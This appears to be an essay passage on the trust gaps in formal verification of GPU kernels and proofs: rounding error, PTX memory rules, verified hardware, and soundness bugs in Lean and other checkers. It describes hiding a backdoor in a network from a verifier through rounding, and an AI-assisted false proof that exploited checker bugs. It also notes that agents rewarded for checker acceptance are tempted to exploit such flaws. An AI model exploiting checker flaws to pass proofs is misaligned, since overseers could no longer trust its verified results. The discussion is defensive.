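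In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding to hide a backdoor in a network from a leading verifier. Small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) also attacked networks that nobody had tampered with, by searching for inputs that a verifier had wrongly certified as safe.

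One remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result of one addition by at most about one part in 17 million. For 100,000,000 + 1, that allows an error of about 6, so a final answer of 1 can't be trusted. Tools such as Gappa and FPTaylor apply such rules automatically, and TensorLean's proofs also include an error bound.

The bounds describe the worst case, so they can be too loose to use. For a million positive numbers added one at a time, the error bound is about 6% of the total, although the errors usually largely cancel. If the kernel adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only 20 additions, and the bound falls to about 0.0001%. Fast GPU kernels already split long sums among many threads, so their bounds can be much tighter than a simple loop's.

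### From PTX to the chip

A verifier works with a description of PTX that its developers wrote, usually from NVIDIA's documentation. *AI as a Compiler* (2026), which compiles Triton kernels without the Triton compiler, had to extend Volta before it could check code for recent GPUs. The project added asynchronous copies, which Volta now treats as unfinished until the right barrier, and several families of tensor core instructions. A proof depends on such descriptions being correct. If Volta treated a copy as finished one instruction too early, it could approve a kernel that reads a tile before the tile arrives.

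The hardest part to describe is the memory model, the set of rules for what a thread may read when other threads write to the same memory. Suppose thread 0 stores 42 in a cell called `data` and then sets `ready` to 1, while thread 1 waits until `ready` is 1 and then reads `data`. On a GPU the two writes may become visible in the opposite order, so thread 1 can still read whatever `data` held before. PTX has instructions that enforce the order, either within one block or more widely.

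NVIDIA published PTX's memory rules in English, and the 2019 paper *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* gave the first formal version. Unlike some competing models, PTX defines what can happen when a program has a data race, which makes its rules more complicated. The researchers wrote out how a compiler should translate C++ synchronization into PTX. They tested this translation with Alloy, a tool that searches small cases for counterexamples, and then proved it correct for programs of any size in Coq (now called Rocq). A compiler that follows the translation therefore preserves the meaning of the synchronization, but the proof doesn't show that NVIDIA's chips obey the rules.

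The rules have also grown since 2019, when NVIDIA's Hopper generation was still to come. Hopper introduced the "async proxy", a set of rules for memory operations by units such as the one that copies tiles. These operations are not ordered with those of ordinary threads unless the programmer takes extra steps. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, begins, "Probably no one really understands CUDA's async proxy." It describes races that occurred when ordinary threads and the asynchronous units took turns using the same shared memory, and reports the same pattern in other kernels. A verifier whose memory model lacks these rules could approve all of these kernels. SentryWard's assumption that every write is immediately visible to all threads carries a similar risk.

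A chip's designer can remove this layer of trust. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, presents a GPU called Mangrove with a proof in Rocq that the design correctly implements its instruction set. Earlier research on GPU programs had assumed an abstract machine that nobody had proved to match any hardware.

Mangrove's core works on several instructions at once and may finish them out of order, which is where hardware bugs tend to occur. Lee's specification describes each instruction separately, as if the core ran them one by one. He proved that the core matches this description, added a specification of the memory system, and then proved that if a program has no data race, its memory operations on the whole machine behave as if they happened one at a time in some order. The proof covers any number of warps and threads per warp,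 as long as both numbers are powers of two greater than 1.

Lee also verified a 22-instruction kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Combining that proof with the hardware proof gives a single theorem that extends from the kernel's code down to the circuit design. If the main processor loads the right program and data, the list it gets back contains the right sums.

The design runs on a reconfigurable chip at 125 megahertz, about half the clock speed of Vortex, the open-source GPU whose instructions it uses. NVIDIA's GPUs are much faster and more complicated, and outsiders can't do the same for them without access to their designs. Mangrove shows that a GPU company could do it, though it would probably be expensive.

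For NVIDIA's hardware, `ptxas` also remains in the trusted base. Developers can avoid trusting a compiler by proving facts about the machine code, which Leip gives as a main reason for verifying x86 programs at that level. Zellic's proof covers everything a small Linux program does, including the standard C library inside it. The same is hard to do below PTX, where NVIDIA's public documentation ends. A verifier can also reject code that runs correctly only because of what the compiler does, as with the missing wait in CUTLASS.

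A proof about a design does not cover a chip that has developed a fault. Engineers deal with silent data corruption in other ways, such as repeating a calculation on a different machine and comparing the results.

### Bugs in the proof checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lothar Collatz had conjectured that repeating a procedure (halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add 1) eventually reaches 1 from any positive whole number. Kumar's proof was wrong, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof.

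De Moura (2026) describes the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define types of data that contain other types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. A container type can have a parameter that none of its contents use. When a definition used such a container, the kernel dropped the unused parameter without checking it. An invalid expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which any theorem can be proved.

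Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage rejects the bad expression. To trigger it, someone has to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the copy he used was a week old and contained a different one, which its developers had just fixed. The proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

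In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam, who had built Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these came from a deliberate search, Paulson could still say that no independent checker has exposed a false proof published in good faith. But if both programs check a proof, a forger would need to find matching bugs in the two.

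In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that checks a proof with several kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided the usual set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular. A bug in its compiler or runtime could also make con-leche fail, so Lean's developers made a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's runtime and Rust's.

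Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a runtime bug. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings, not in the kernel's rules.

Large proofs are also hard to check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He wouldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The no-crash proofs for 123 libraries are more than ten times as long in total, and although they are in separate pieces, few outsiders will have the equipment to check them all.

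Many kernel verifiers depend on software with much less protection than Lean has. Racer's "equivalent" verdicts rely on SymPy and Z3, both far larger than a proof checker. Such solvers do have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Counterexamples carry less risk because a programmer can run them.

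### Tests have assumptions too

A proof about a kernel has value despite these gaps. If `ptxas` has a bug, a proof about the PTX still rules out the missing barriers and wrong indexes it covers, and the compiler bug would have been there without the proof. Racer ignores rounding and relies on `ptxas`, SymPy and Z3 being correct, yet it found real bugs.

A differential test uses the real compiler, chip and rounding, so the tester doesn't have to assume anything about them for the inputs tried. But the tester still has to assume that other inputs, thread schedules and memory contents wouldn't cause failures, that the reference is correct, and that the tolerance is appropriate.

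Tests and proofs rest on different assumptions, so a few tests add a lot to a proof. A team that has verified a kernel can run it on ordinary inputs after every `ptxas` update. These tests would reveal a translation error that affects most inputs. The proof covers the rare inputs that the tests would miss, as long as `ptxas` translates the kernel correctly.

The objection is correct when the answer depends on something the proof leaves out. Suppose a company wants to know whether it can switch a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without making its output worse. In real numbers, the two versions are the same formula, so proving them equivalent doesn't help. The company needs error bounds, or more likely a trial run.

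A gap between what a proof assumes and what actually runs is more dangerous when someone wants to exploit it. An honest programmer is unlikely to write a unit that adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million, but someone hiding a backdoor will look for such a trick. An AI agent that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof has a similar incentive to exploit flaws in the checker. Anyone who uses networks or proofs from an untrusted source should check the networks with a verifier that accounts for rounding, and the proofs with more than one proof checker.

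The gap is widest when a proof depends on a model of the outside world, as in the proposal to verify an AI system's decisions about an electricity grid. An engineer can compare a description of PTX with NVIDIA's manual and test it by running small programs on the chip, but no manual describes a city's electricity demand. If the model assumes a mild day, a heat wave could overload the lines even if every step of the proof is correct.
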